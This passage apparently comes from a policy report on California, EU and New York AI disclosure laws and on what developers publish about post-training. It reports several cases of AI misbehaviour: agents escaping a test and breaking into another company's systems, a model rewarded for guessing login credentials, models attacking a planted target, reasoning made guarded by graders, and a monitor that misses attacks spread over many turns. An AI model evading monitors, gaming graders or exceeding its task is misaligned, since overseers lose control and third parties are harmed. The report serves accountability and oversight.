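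### What the state receives in confidence

Large frontier developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office must limit access to staff who specifically need the information, and California's public records law doesn't apply to the summaries. SB 53 doesn't list what a summary must contain, so a company can decide whether to mention training.

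The definition of catastrophic risk narrows these summaries further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An agent that deletes one customer's files is far outside this definition, even if badly designed graders led it to do so.

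Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
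- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, would therefore not count as a loss of control unless somebody was hurt. It might count as deception, but the developer would first have to decide that the agent had deceived it and that catastrophic risk had increased. The developer's report has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. An investigator would need another way to find out what in the training had caused the behaviour.

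The public sees none of these reports. From January 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about them once a year.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

Information can also come from employees. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against staff who report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the authority to act. It also bans contracts that would prevent such reports, so a confidentiality agreement about training methods can't block them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

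SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who writes graders may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to other staff. An employee's report must concern a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Because SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose training methods, keeping them secret is not itself a violation. An engineer who knew that a grader had read Larch 2's reasoning would have a stronger case if the company's published framework promised that this would never happen, since failing to follow the framework is a violation.

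Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it, and normally share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For Larch 2's maker, $1 million is about 0.05% of annual revenue, while it could lose 3% under the EU rules. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish their seven items, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

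### How redaction works

SB 53 lets frontier developers redact the documents it requires them to publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. As far as the reason for secrecy allows, the developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version. It must also keep the redacted information for five years.

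Suppose that Larch 2's maker is summarising its assessment of cyber risk, and the full text reads:

> Larch 2 completed 31 of 50 simulated attacks on company networks, compared with 12 for Larch. Most of the gain followed the addition of 4,000 security tasks, which gave 1 point for a working exploit and deducted 0.2 for each step that a defender detected. A monitor blocks such attacks but misses some that the agent spreads over many turns.

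The company could publish this version:

> Larch 2 completed 31 of 50 simulated attacks on company networks, against 12 for Larch. Most of the gain followed a change in training. [Removed: number of tasks and reward rule. Reasons: trade secret, public safety.] A monitor blocks such attacks. [Removed: details of a safeguard. Reason: public safety.]

The company has to match each redaction to a permitted reason. The reward rule would be useful to both rivals and attackers, so two reasons apply. The gap in the monitor concerns public safety more than the company's cybersecurity, because the monitor protects other people's networks.

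The company may also remove only what is necessary. It could hardly justify removing the rise from 12 to 31, since knowing those figures wouldn't help anyone build or attack anything. Embarrassment over a bad result is not one of the permitted reasons for removing it.

The second note is deliberately vaguer than the first. If the company wrote that it had redacted a description of a known gap in the monitor, attackers would know to look for one, so the rule allows a less specific description. Readers then have to trust the company about a redaction that might matter a great deal. No official approves the redactions beforehand, and the company never has to publish the removed text, even after the reason for secrecy has lapsed.

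#### What a company never wrote down

The company could have avoided the duties that come with redaction by publishing a shorter summary: "Larch 2 completed 31 of 50 simulated attacks on company networks. A monitor blocks such attacks." This still summarizes the assessment's result, but the company would have no removal to describe or justify and no text to keep for five years, and readers would have no sign that anything was left out. SB 53 doesn't define redaction, but condensing an internal document into a summary probably doesn't count as one, because the law requires a summary.

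The false-statement rule limits what a summary can leave out, since a short summary can mislead. A company might break the rule by saying that a monitor blocks such attacks without adding that it misses some. But leaving out the reward rule misleads nobody about the risk, so a company can do it freely. It can also leave out almost everything else about training methods, because none of the required contents covers them. The redaction rule therefore puts more work on a developer that starts from a detailed account than on one that never offers any detail. Readers of Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview at least know that something is missing.

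#### Who can see the removed text

SB 53 requires developers to keep the text they redact but gives no one the power to demand it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, but no unredacted document like the Model Report that the EU's AI Office receives.

The attorney general could presumably obtain the text as evidence in a lawsuit over a suspected violation, or through investigative powers under other California law. Either would require some reason for suspicion. A well-written redaction note gives little, but a whistleblower could supply one. The five-year rule would then help because the company could not lawfully have destroyed the text, although the list of punishable failures doesn't specifically mention failing to keep it.

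### AB 2013 and training data

AB 2013 has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it covers Larch as well as Larch 2. It also has no general exemption for open-weight models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, publicly available to Californians. The duty also covers systems released since January 2022. It doesn't apply to systems that serve only security and integrity purposes, systems that only operate aircraft, or defence systems available only to federal bodies.

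The statute lists 12 topics. The developer names the sources or owners of its datasets and explains how the data serves the system's purpose. It describes the kinds of data and gives the number of data points, as a range or an estimate if necessary. It also states whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data, how it cleaned the data, when it collected and first used it, and whether it used synthetic data.

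AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't define how much detail that means. The attorney general had issued no guidance as of January 2026 (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*), so a developer that wants to protect a secret has to keep the summary general.

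#### Whether environments and graders count

As Sokhansanj reads the statute, the summary covers data used to train, test, validate or fine-tune a system. That clearly includes pretraining text and the answers people compare in preference tuning. Agent training is harder to classify because the material includes working software as well as data. The statute doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and neither Sokhansanj nor Hattingh discusses training environments. The table gives a plausible reading for Larch.

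| Part of Larch's training | Does AB 2013 cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and code | Yes | Ordinary training data |
| Human preferences between answers | Yes | Data used for fine-tuning |
| Task instructions and faulty software projects | Probably | A collection of items on which the company trained the model |
| Larch's own recorded attempts | Probably, under the question on synthetic data | A model generated them for use in training |
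| Simulated office programs | Unclear | Software that reacts to the agent, though it may contain data |
| Graders, reward rule and monitor | Probably not | They determine how the model learns from data |

Larch's maker could cover the third and fourth rows in one sentence: "We also used about 50,000 synthetic software and office tasks, created in 2026, to improve Larch's ability to complete work in several steps." An outsider would learn that the company trained Larch on simulated tasks, but not that 5% of them reproduced security flaws. The requirement to explain how the data serves the system's purpose is the most likely to reveal this, because it's difficult to describe security tasks honestly without mentioning security. But a company could still group them with the repair tasks in its description.

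According to a brief supporting California by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, AB 2013 doesn't require developers to identify algorithms or reveal source code. On that reading, AB 2013 doesn't cover whether a grader saw the agent's reasoning, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish that information either.

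#### What OpenAI and Anthropic posted

According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of data collection to around 2018. "Human trainers" presumably covers preference tuning, and "synthetic data" could cover anything from generated textbook exercises to a large collection of agent tasks.

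Sokhansanj describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings as high-level and general, particularly OpenAI's. If the attorney general accepts OpenAI's summary as sufficient, other developers will have little legal reason to write more, and xAI's claim that complying would expose its secrets will be weaker.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the first summaries were due. The next day it posted a brief summary of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued.

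#### The trade-secret claim

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that such property can include trade secrets. xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that a model is only as good as its data and that developers spend heavily on finding sources their competitors don't use. The company says that publishing the details would give rivals a "roadmap", while consumers mostly care about how well a model performs.

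Hattingh thinks the claim depends on how specific the required information is. A developer can state that it filters its data without describing a filter it invented. How it divides data between the first stage of training and post-training might be a genuine secret, but AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose that. The same distinction would protect most developers if a state required them to disclose safety-relevant training facts, such as whether graders read the reasoning.

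xAI has a better argument about timing. A company's claim is stronger if it could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information, and AB 2013 covers models that developers released before the law existed. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was so new that developers had no tradition of secrecy to rely on. Hattingh also concedes that disclosure to a regulator might meet part of the public interest. That is a reasonable point in xAI's favour, although a regulator's file would be no use to a customer choosing between products.

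#### Why the judge refused an injunction

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he agreed that xAI faced a credible risk of enforcement and could therefore bring the case. But he found its description of its claimed trade secrets too general. xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. In the order, he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

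He didn't rule out that datasets could be trade secrets, so xAI can try again with specific facts. Courts can let a company file such facts under seal, so it doesn't have to publish a secret to defend it.

The judge also rejected the argument that the law was too vague, at least at this stage, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

xAI came closest to winning on free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak, and courts apply tests of differing strictness.

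| Test | What California has to show | Position in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule tightly fitted to it | xAI wants this test |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal applied this test |
| The *Zauderer* test, for factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology wants this test |

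The level of scrutiny depends mainly on whether the summaries are commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely. Judge Bernal thought they probably were, because they help people decide whether to use a product. He did not decide whether the law goes further than necessary. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood required for an injunction.

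#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its reply brief in September, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California argued that the summaries contain facts about a product and that xAI had still not identified a secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises another brief on California's side, which argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about their systems and that such laws should face only a relaxed test.

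In its brief, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the summaries to the ingredient list on food. It answers xAI's objection that the company has no economic motive to publish them by arguing that drug makers have no motive to list side effects either. The ingredient comparison works well for data sources, but it would help California less if the state ever required developers to publish reward rules, because food companies list their ingredients but keep their recipes secret. A statement that graders read the model's reasoning is somewhere in between, perhaps like "pasteurised" on a milk carton. It describes a production step that matters to buyers and gives competitors nothing to copy.

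The same court's 9 November decision on California's climate disclosure laws may indicate how it will reason. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the judges allowed the state to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated those reports as factual commercial speech, although one of the three judges disagreed and would have blocked the requirement. The court found that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment: reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, and reports on climate-related financial risks, which call for predictions and subjective judgements.

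A developer's summary of its own training data resembles the emissions disclosures that the court allowed, because the sources and dates are facts about how the company made its product. xAI could still argue that data collected by other firms is more like a supplier's emissions, but a dataset goes directly into the product a customer uses.

SB 53 may be more exposed to this reasoning than AB 2013, because its public documents contain assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve prediction and judgement, much like the climate-risk reports. In January, Hattingh had expected SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be legally safer than AB 2013 because they exempt trade secrets and protect the public from much greater harm. That still seems right for the trade-secret claim, but the November decision makes it less certain for free speech. If the court reasons the same way again, a state could more easily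 defend requiring a factual answer about training, such as the share of episodes in which graders read the reasoning, than requiring a developer's opinion of how dangerous its model is.

Three judges heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and appeared sceptical of its case, citing their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. Until the court rules, AB 2013 remains in force and the proceedings before Judge Bernal are on hold. The ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary protection, so the constitutional questions may take much longer to settle.

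### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 law-firm briefing on Mondaq. Hattingh says that it and SB 53 require frontier companies to disclose how they reduce catastrophic risks. Neither Hattingh nor Sokhansanj mentions a duty to describe training methods. As in California, a developer might include some training facts when describing its safeguards, but only where it thinks they help explain a safeguard.

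Hattingh reports that New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, explicitly exempts trade secrets. The exemption makes the law easier to defend in court, but Hattingh warns that it also creates problems. How serious they are in New York depends on whether developers must describe what they redact and whether any official can read the full text. If an official has the right to read it, New York's rule would be considerably stronger than California's, even if both laws let companies keep the same secrets from the public.

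### If federal law overrides the states

A federal law could pre-empt, or override, any of these state rules. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. The contract exception could matter for agents that a company trains for military hacking, as could the EU's national security exception.

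SB 53 also lets developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of reporting to California, if the Office of Emergency Services has designated those rules. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rules also violates SB 53, so the state can still seek a penalty. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on catastrophic risk that date from 2025 or later.

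If Congress removed SB 53 without replacing it, the public would lose little direct information about training methods, because the act doesn't require developers to disclose them. The larger losses would be the ban on misleading safety statements and the protection for employees who report a violation. Overriding AB 2013 would end the only one of these duties that directly concerns how developers make their models. At least one federal proposal partly overlaps with AB 2013. PPC Land mentions the TRAIN Act, a Senate bill from July 2025 that would require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted material in training data.

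## What developers publish about post-training and what they leave out

European and Californian law requires little disclosure from developers about post-training, so the public depends mostly on what companies choose to put in system cards and technical reports. Their choices differ widely. In 2026 Xiaomi published its training settings and about 7,000 of its tasks. The same year, OpenAI used a single paragraph to describe how a more capable model learned to reason, and it had already published that paragraph about an earlier model.

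### The official training sections

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking under its own safety framework. In two short paragraphs on training, OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It adds that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The section doesn't mention environments, graders, rewards or computing power, so it is a level 1 disclosure.

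The second paragraph also appears in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, where OpenAI wrote more about its data, including its use of classifiers to keep out harmful material. OpenAI said less about training data in the card for the other model, which is more dangerous.

OpenAI has given one figure for computing power. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at a site in Texas. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how long the chips ran, since they do ten times as much work in 100 days as in 10. It also doesn't show how much of the work was reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, names as one of three areas in which the company made "big bets".

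Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, is over 200 pages long, but its section on training data and process takes up less than a page. In that section, Anthropic lists the kinds of data it used (public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models) and says that "rigorous post-training" then brought the model's behaviour into line with its published constitution. In a separate section, Anthropic adds that it pays workers to choose between answers and to attack the model in tests. These disclosures only just reach level 2.

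The successor model, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found no meaningful difference between the new model's training section and the earlier ones. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers the generation before Fable 5.1 and lists its architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

### Training facts in the safety sections

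The more useful details about training appear outside the training section, where developers explain a test result or a fault. In the best example from Anthropic's card, some reinforcement learning environments in which the model operated a computer through its screen accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials. This could happen if a grader checks only that the agent finished the task, not how it got past the login page. The habit then spread to computer-use environments that Anthropic had kept out of training.

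Anthropic audited every environment in its computer-use mix and removed the faulty ones from future runs. It had already trained Mythos 5.1 in the faulty environments, so a firm that gives the model access to its systems has good reason to limit login attempts. Anthropic disclosed the fault, the kind of environment and the remedy (part of level 3) without giving an attacker anything to train with. It also reported that the model mentioned being graded more often in coding environments than in alignment ones, and that its rate of successful cheating in training was at or near the lowest of any recent Claude model.

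A developer can disclose a useful fact about training in one sentence. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's hacking skill probably comes from its general ability rather than targeted training. An evaluator can conclude that leaving security tasks out of training doesn't prevent the model from gaining hacking skill.

OpenAI's card also contains more than its training section suggests. OpenAI discloses that:

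- its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks;
- it uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train the model against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read;
- it trained Astra to pause for the user's approval before certain consequential actions, such as purchases;
- it built protections for teenagers into post-training, and trained the model to refuse more when a user has been flagged as high risk.

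These items identify what OpenAI trained for, which is level 2. They don't reveal the tasks or how large the penalties were.

#### Whether the model had practised for the test

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test system. An agent should not attack that target, even if it repeatedly fails at the real task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did.

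The result would mean much less if Astra had encountered planted targets in training. OpenAI says it did not build such training environments "specifically to target this evaluation", which leaves open whether it built similar ones for another purpose. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating whether any training environment contained a planted target outside the assigned task.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training ended and how the planted-target test related to training. Two other tests, which check whether an agent respects a blocked command or a warning, were built after training, and Astra did better than its predecessor on both. Those results are stronger evidence than results from a test the model might have been trained for, and OpenAI needed only a few sentences to provide this information.

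### What the EU form brought out

OpenAI completed its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the form that the AI Act requires, the day before Astra went on sale in Europe. It is seven pages long and gives more detail about data than the system card's training section. Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. OpenAI trained it on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and on some data collected as late as August 2026, about a month before release. Experienced professionals created data representing office and other knowledge work.

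In its answer on synthetic data, OpenAI states that it generated some of the data with its own models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Graders had accidentally read the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which may have taught that model to be guarded in its reasoning, and Astra could have learned to do the same from its text. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. This doesn't show that the accident caused the difference, and the form doesn't state whether the synthetic data included any written reasoning. Outsiders know to ask about the connection because the Commission's template has a box for the models that generated the data.

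Specific questions on the form can still get vague answers. Asked to summarize the most relevant domain names it had crawled, OpenAI listed types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, without naming any domains. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The size bands are also too wide to separate the leading developers. For example, Xiaomi's 30 trillion tokens would fall in the same top band as Astra's. Other companies complete the form too, including Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The form has no box for environments, graders or rewards.

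### System cards and open-weight reports compared

Open-weight developers write technical reports mainly for other engineers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 report is the most detailed of the recent ones discussed here. The table compares it with the two system cards.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | None in the training section | Some types named when discussing faults | Share of each of five categories; about 7,000 tasks released |
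| Graders and rewards | Penalty for cheating mentioned | Some environments rewarded guessing credentials | Settings published; graders released with the tasks |
| Computing for reinforcement learning | Chip count for the whole training | None in the training section | $2.6 million for one run |
| Safety training | Several kinds named | Training towards a published constitution | Correction for cheating during training |
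| Level of detail | 1, with level 2 facts elsewhere | 1 to 2, and part of level 3 for one fault | 4, and level 5 for the released tasks |

DeepSeek's R1 report falls between the two types, at level 2 with part of level 4, but it covers a reasoning model, not an agent trained on long tasks. Large companies outside China can be open too, as Microsoft AI was in its report on MAI-Thinking-1.

Xiaomi ranks well ahead on this scale, which measures how close a disclosure comes to a full training recipe, not how useful it is to a customer. A hospital deciding whether to let an agent handle logins learns more from Anthropic's account of credential guessing than it would from a learning rate. A university team studying how reward hacking develops gets more from Xiaomi's tasks, which it can run, than from a paragraph about a fault in another developer's environments.

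### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of the best-known survey measuring how open AI companies are. It scores each company out of 100 on indicators covering how it builds a model, what the model is like and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. Open model developers scored above average, as did companies that sell mainly to businesses, companies that prepare their own transparency reports, and signatories of the EU Code of Practice. The signatories' scores don't prove that the Code made them more open, because a company that already discloses a lot gives up less by signing. A fair test would compare the same companies' disclosures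 before and after they signed.

The fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The 2025 edition added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies averaged 58 and three newcomers scored 20 each, the average would drop to about 49 although none of the ten had become more secretive. Harder questions could lower it further. The researchers still describe the change as a deterioration, and the shrinking data paragraph in OpenAI's system cards is at least consistent with that.

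The index has a more basic weakness for agent training. Its headline results on training concern data and compute, the usual topics for a model that mostly learns to predict text. A company could gain points for describing its web data while disclosing nothing about the environments used to train the model as an agent. An index of this kind also gives credit for disclosures without establishing that they are true.

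### What safety frameworks promise

A system card describes one model after the developer has trained it. A safety framework sets out in advance how the company will manage serious risks, so one would expect it to contain a promise about disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance criteria include transparency.

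Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best practice in the group on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 100% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 0% and 50%, their averages are 50% and 25%, but the ceiling is 75%. The gap between the median and the ceiling means that competitors have already made many of the commitments a typical company lacks. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the ceiling 75%.

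The commitments are often too vague for an outsider to check. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. Some weakened their commitments in revisions, and without a log explaining the changes, readers can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

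SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. If Larch 2's maker promised to "publish the share of training episodes in which graders read the reasoning", anybody could check whether it had done so, whereas a promise to "share relevant information about training where appropriate" would be impossible to check.

The wording most directly relevant to withholding methods is in Microsoft's framework, which promises to disclose information with care to minimise information hazards. The principle is reasonable, but by itself it lets the company decide what counts as a hazard and doesn't commit it to telling readers when it has left something out. It evidently doesn't require silence about methods in general, given the MAI-Thinking-1 report.

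The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so a company with careful practices and a short document would score badly. Scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work by one of the same researchers. The criteria deal mainly with finding, measuring and controlling risks. They cover training chiefly as a safeguard, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests, so even a company with the maximum score might say little about how it trains its agents.

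### The reasons developers give

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. It acted on this in February 2019, when it released a small version of GPT-2 but withheld the largest model, the dataset and the training code for fear of misuse. Over the following months it released larger versions, and in November it published the full model after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

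In its March 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing both competition and the safety implications of large models. It planned to share more with third parties who could advise on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Because OpenAI gave both reasons for the whole list, readers couldn't tell which applied to any one item.

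Open-weight developers now publish methods that a company like OpenAI would have kept to itself in 2023, and European law has forced developers to disclose some facts about training data. The safety reason for withholding methods has also become more concrete. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is a much stronger reason to withhold how a model learned to hack than any OpenAI could give for GPT-2, but it does not strengthen the case for withholding how Astra learned to edit spreadsheets.

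Today's training sections are brief without explanation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states there why it stops where it does.

#### Anthropic's instructions to a reviewer

The closest thing to a written publication rule is a prompt that Anthropic printed in its September card. Before publishing the card, Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussion channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. In the prompt, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be as transparent as it could without disclosing competitively sensitive information, drawing undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims it couldn't substantiate. It also ruled out anything false or misleading in important ways.

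The model rated the draft as accurate but questioned Anthropic's choice of what to include. For example, Anthropic had internally grouped one reported incident with two related observations that the card covered only in aggregate, and Anthropic's list of blind spots omitted some that staff had already identified. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and explained that describing the two observations, which came from outside partners, would require those partners' permission. The need for permission is a reason to withhold information that is separate from concerns about misuse or competitors.

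This is more candid than an unexplained gap, and the rule is good but limited. Its main weakness is that the three exceptions are applied together, so a reader learns that Anthropic may have removed something for competitive reasons or because it was hazardous, but not which reason applied to what. The reviewer was also Anthropic's own model, working under the same constraints, so its approval is weak evidence for anyone who distrusts the company.

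#### Withholding models and know-how

When developers cite safety today, they usually do so to explain why they are restricting a model. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI cited security when it restricted Astra inside the company. GPT-2 is the clearer case of a developer withholding training materials and giving safety as the reason.

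Anthropic has also restricted know-how that its models could pass on. In Hacker News' *System Card*, a discussion thread about the card for Claude Fable 5, a commenter quoted a passage in which Anthropic says it limits how well Claude helps with developing frontier language models, including building systems for the first stage of training and designing AI chips. Its safety reason is that recent models can speed up their own development. Anthropic adds that its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and that the safeguard avoids helping those most willing to break the terms. According to the passage, users would not be able to see this safeguard, unlike those for hacking and biology.

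thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the measure simply as Anthropic not wanting its rivals to use the model for advanced machine learning. By September a version of it was sending requests about AI research to a different model, Claude Opus 5. Protection against distillation raises the same question. Anthropic introduced its strongest yet with Fable 5.2, according to Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, and it protects both the company's lead and the safeguards that a copied model might lack.

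### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

A few omissions are easy to classify as commercial or safety-related. OpenAI gives a commercial reason for not disclosing how much reinforcement learning it used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking, and graders for office tasks, like Larch's, would mainly interest competitors. Hacking exercises are dangerous enough to justify keeping them off the internet.

A company concerned only about misuse would describe its office environments freely and guard its security ones. The training sections in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards describe neither, which suggests that commercial interests explain much of the omission. This inference isn't conclusive, because Bostrom's warning about conspicuous gaps gives a company a safety reason to apply the same rule to both. But a uniform rule could still let a company publish what share of its environments falls into each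 category, including security, while withholding every task.

Anthropic's limit on helping with AI development is harder to judge because it isn't aimed at hackers. It is meant either to slow a dangerous race or to hold back competitors, and both aims would lead to the same restriction. The company's own conduct provides some evidence, because it denies others a use of its models from which it benefits heavily. thezvi reports an estimate by METR that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. Anthropic could answer that it monitors its own use more closely than it can monitor a rival's. That is a fair reason to restrict a reckless competitor but a much weaker reason to restrict a careful competitor or a university, and the quoted passage exempts neither.

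Time is a better test of secrecy about training methods than motive, because a safety reason lapses once anyone can download a model with the same skill, while a commercial reason lasts as long as the method earns money. Anyone can now download models far more capable than GPT-4, so a full account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4 would add very little danger. A company could commit in its framework to publishing a method once models with the same skill are available to download. The GPT-2 release shows that a developer can end a period of secrecy when the risk turns out to be small.

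## Checking training claims without publishing the method

A developer can keep its reward settings private and still let someone else check its claims about them. Usually, it shows the evidence to an outside reviewer, who signs a confidentiality agreement and publishes a judgement. A developer can also use cryptography or secure hardware to prove some claims without revealing the material behind them, but the cryptographic proofs have only been demonstrated on small models.

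### How a confidential review works

Suppose Larch's maker claims that no grader read the agent's reasoning and wants an outsider to confirm it. In most reviews of this kind so far, the company has picked the reviewer. They agree on the questions, the dates and the material. The reviewer reads documents, asks for more and may interview staff. Before publication, the company reads the draft and marks anything that would reveal a secret.

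The company can influence the result at each of these steps. If the agreed question covers only Larch's final training run, for example, the reviewer can truthfully report that no grader read the reasoning, even if one did in an earlier run. A right to remove secrets can also become a right to approve the whole text. METR disclosed that its 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

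METR, a nonprofit, has a standard policy of not charging developers for such assessments, while Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly. The EU's AI Office can read a company's unredacted Model Report without an invitation or a contract.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

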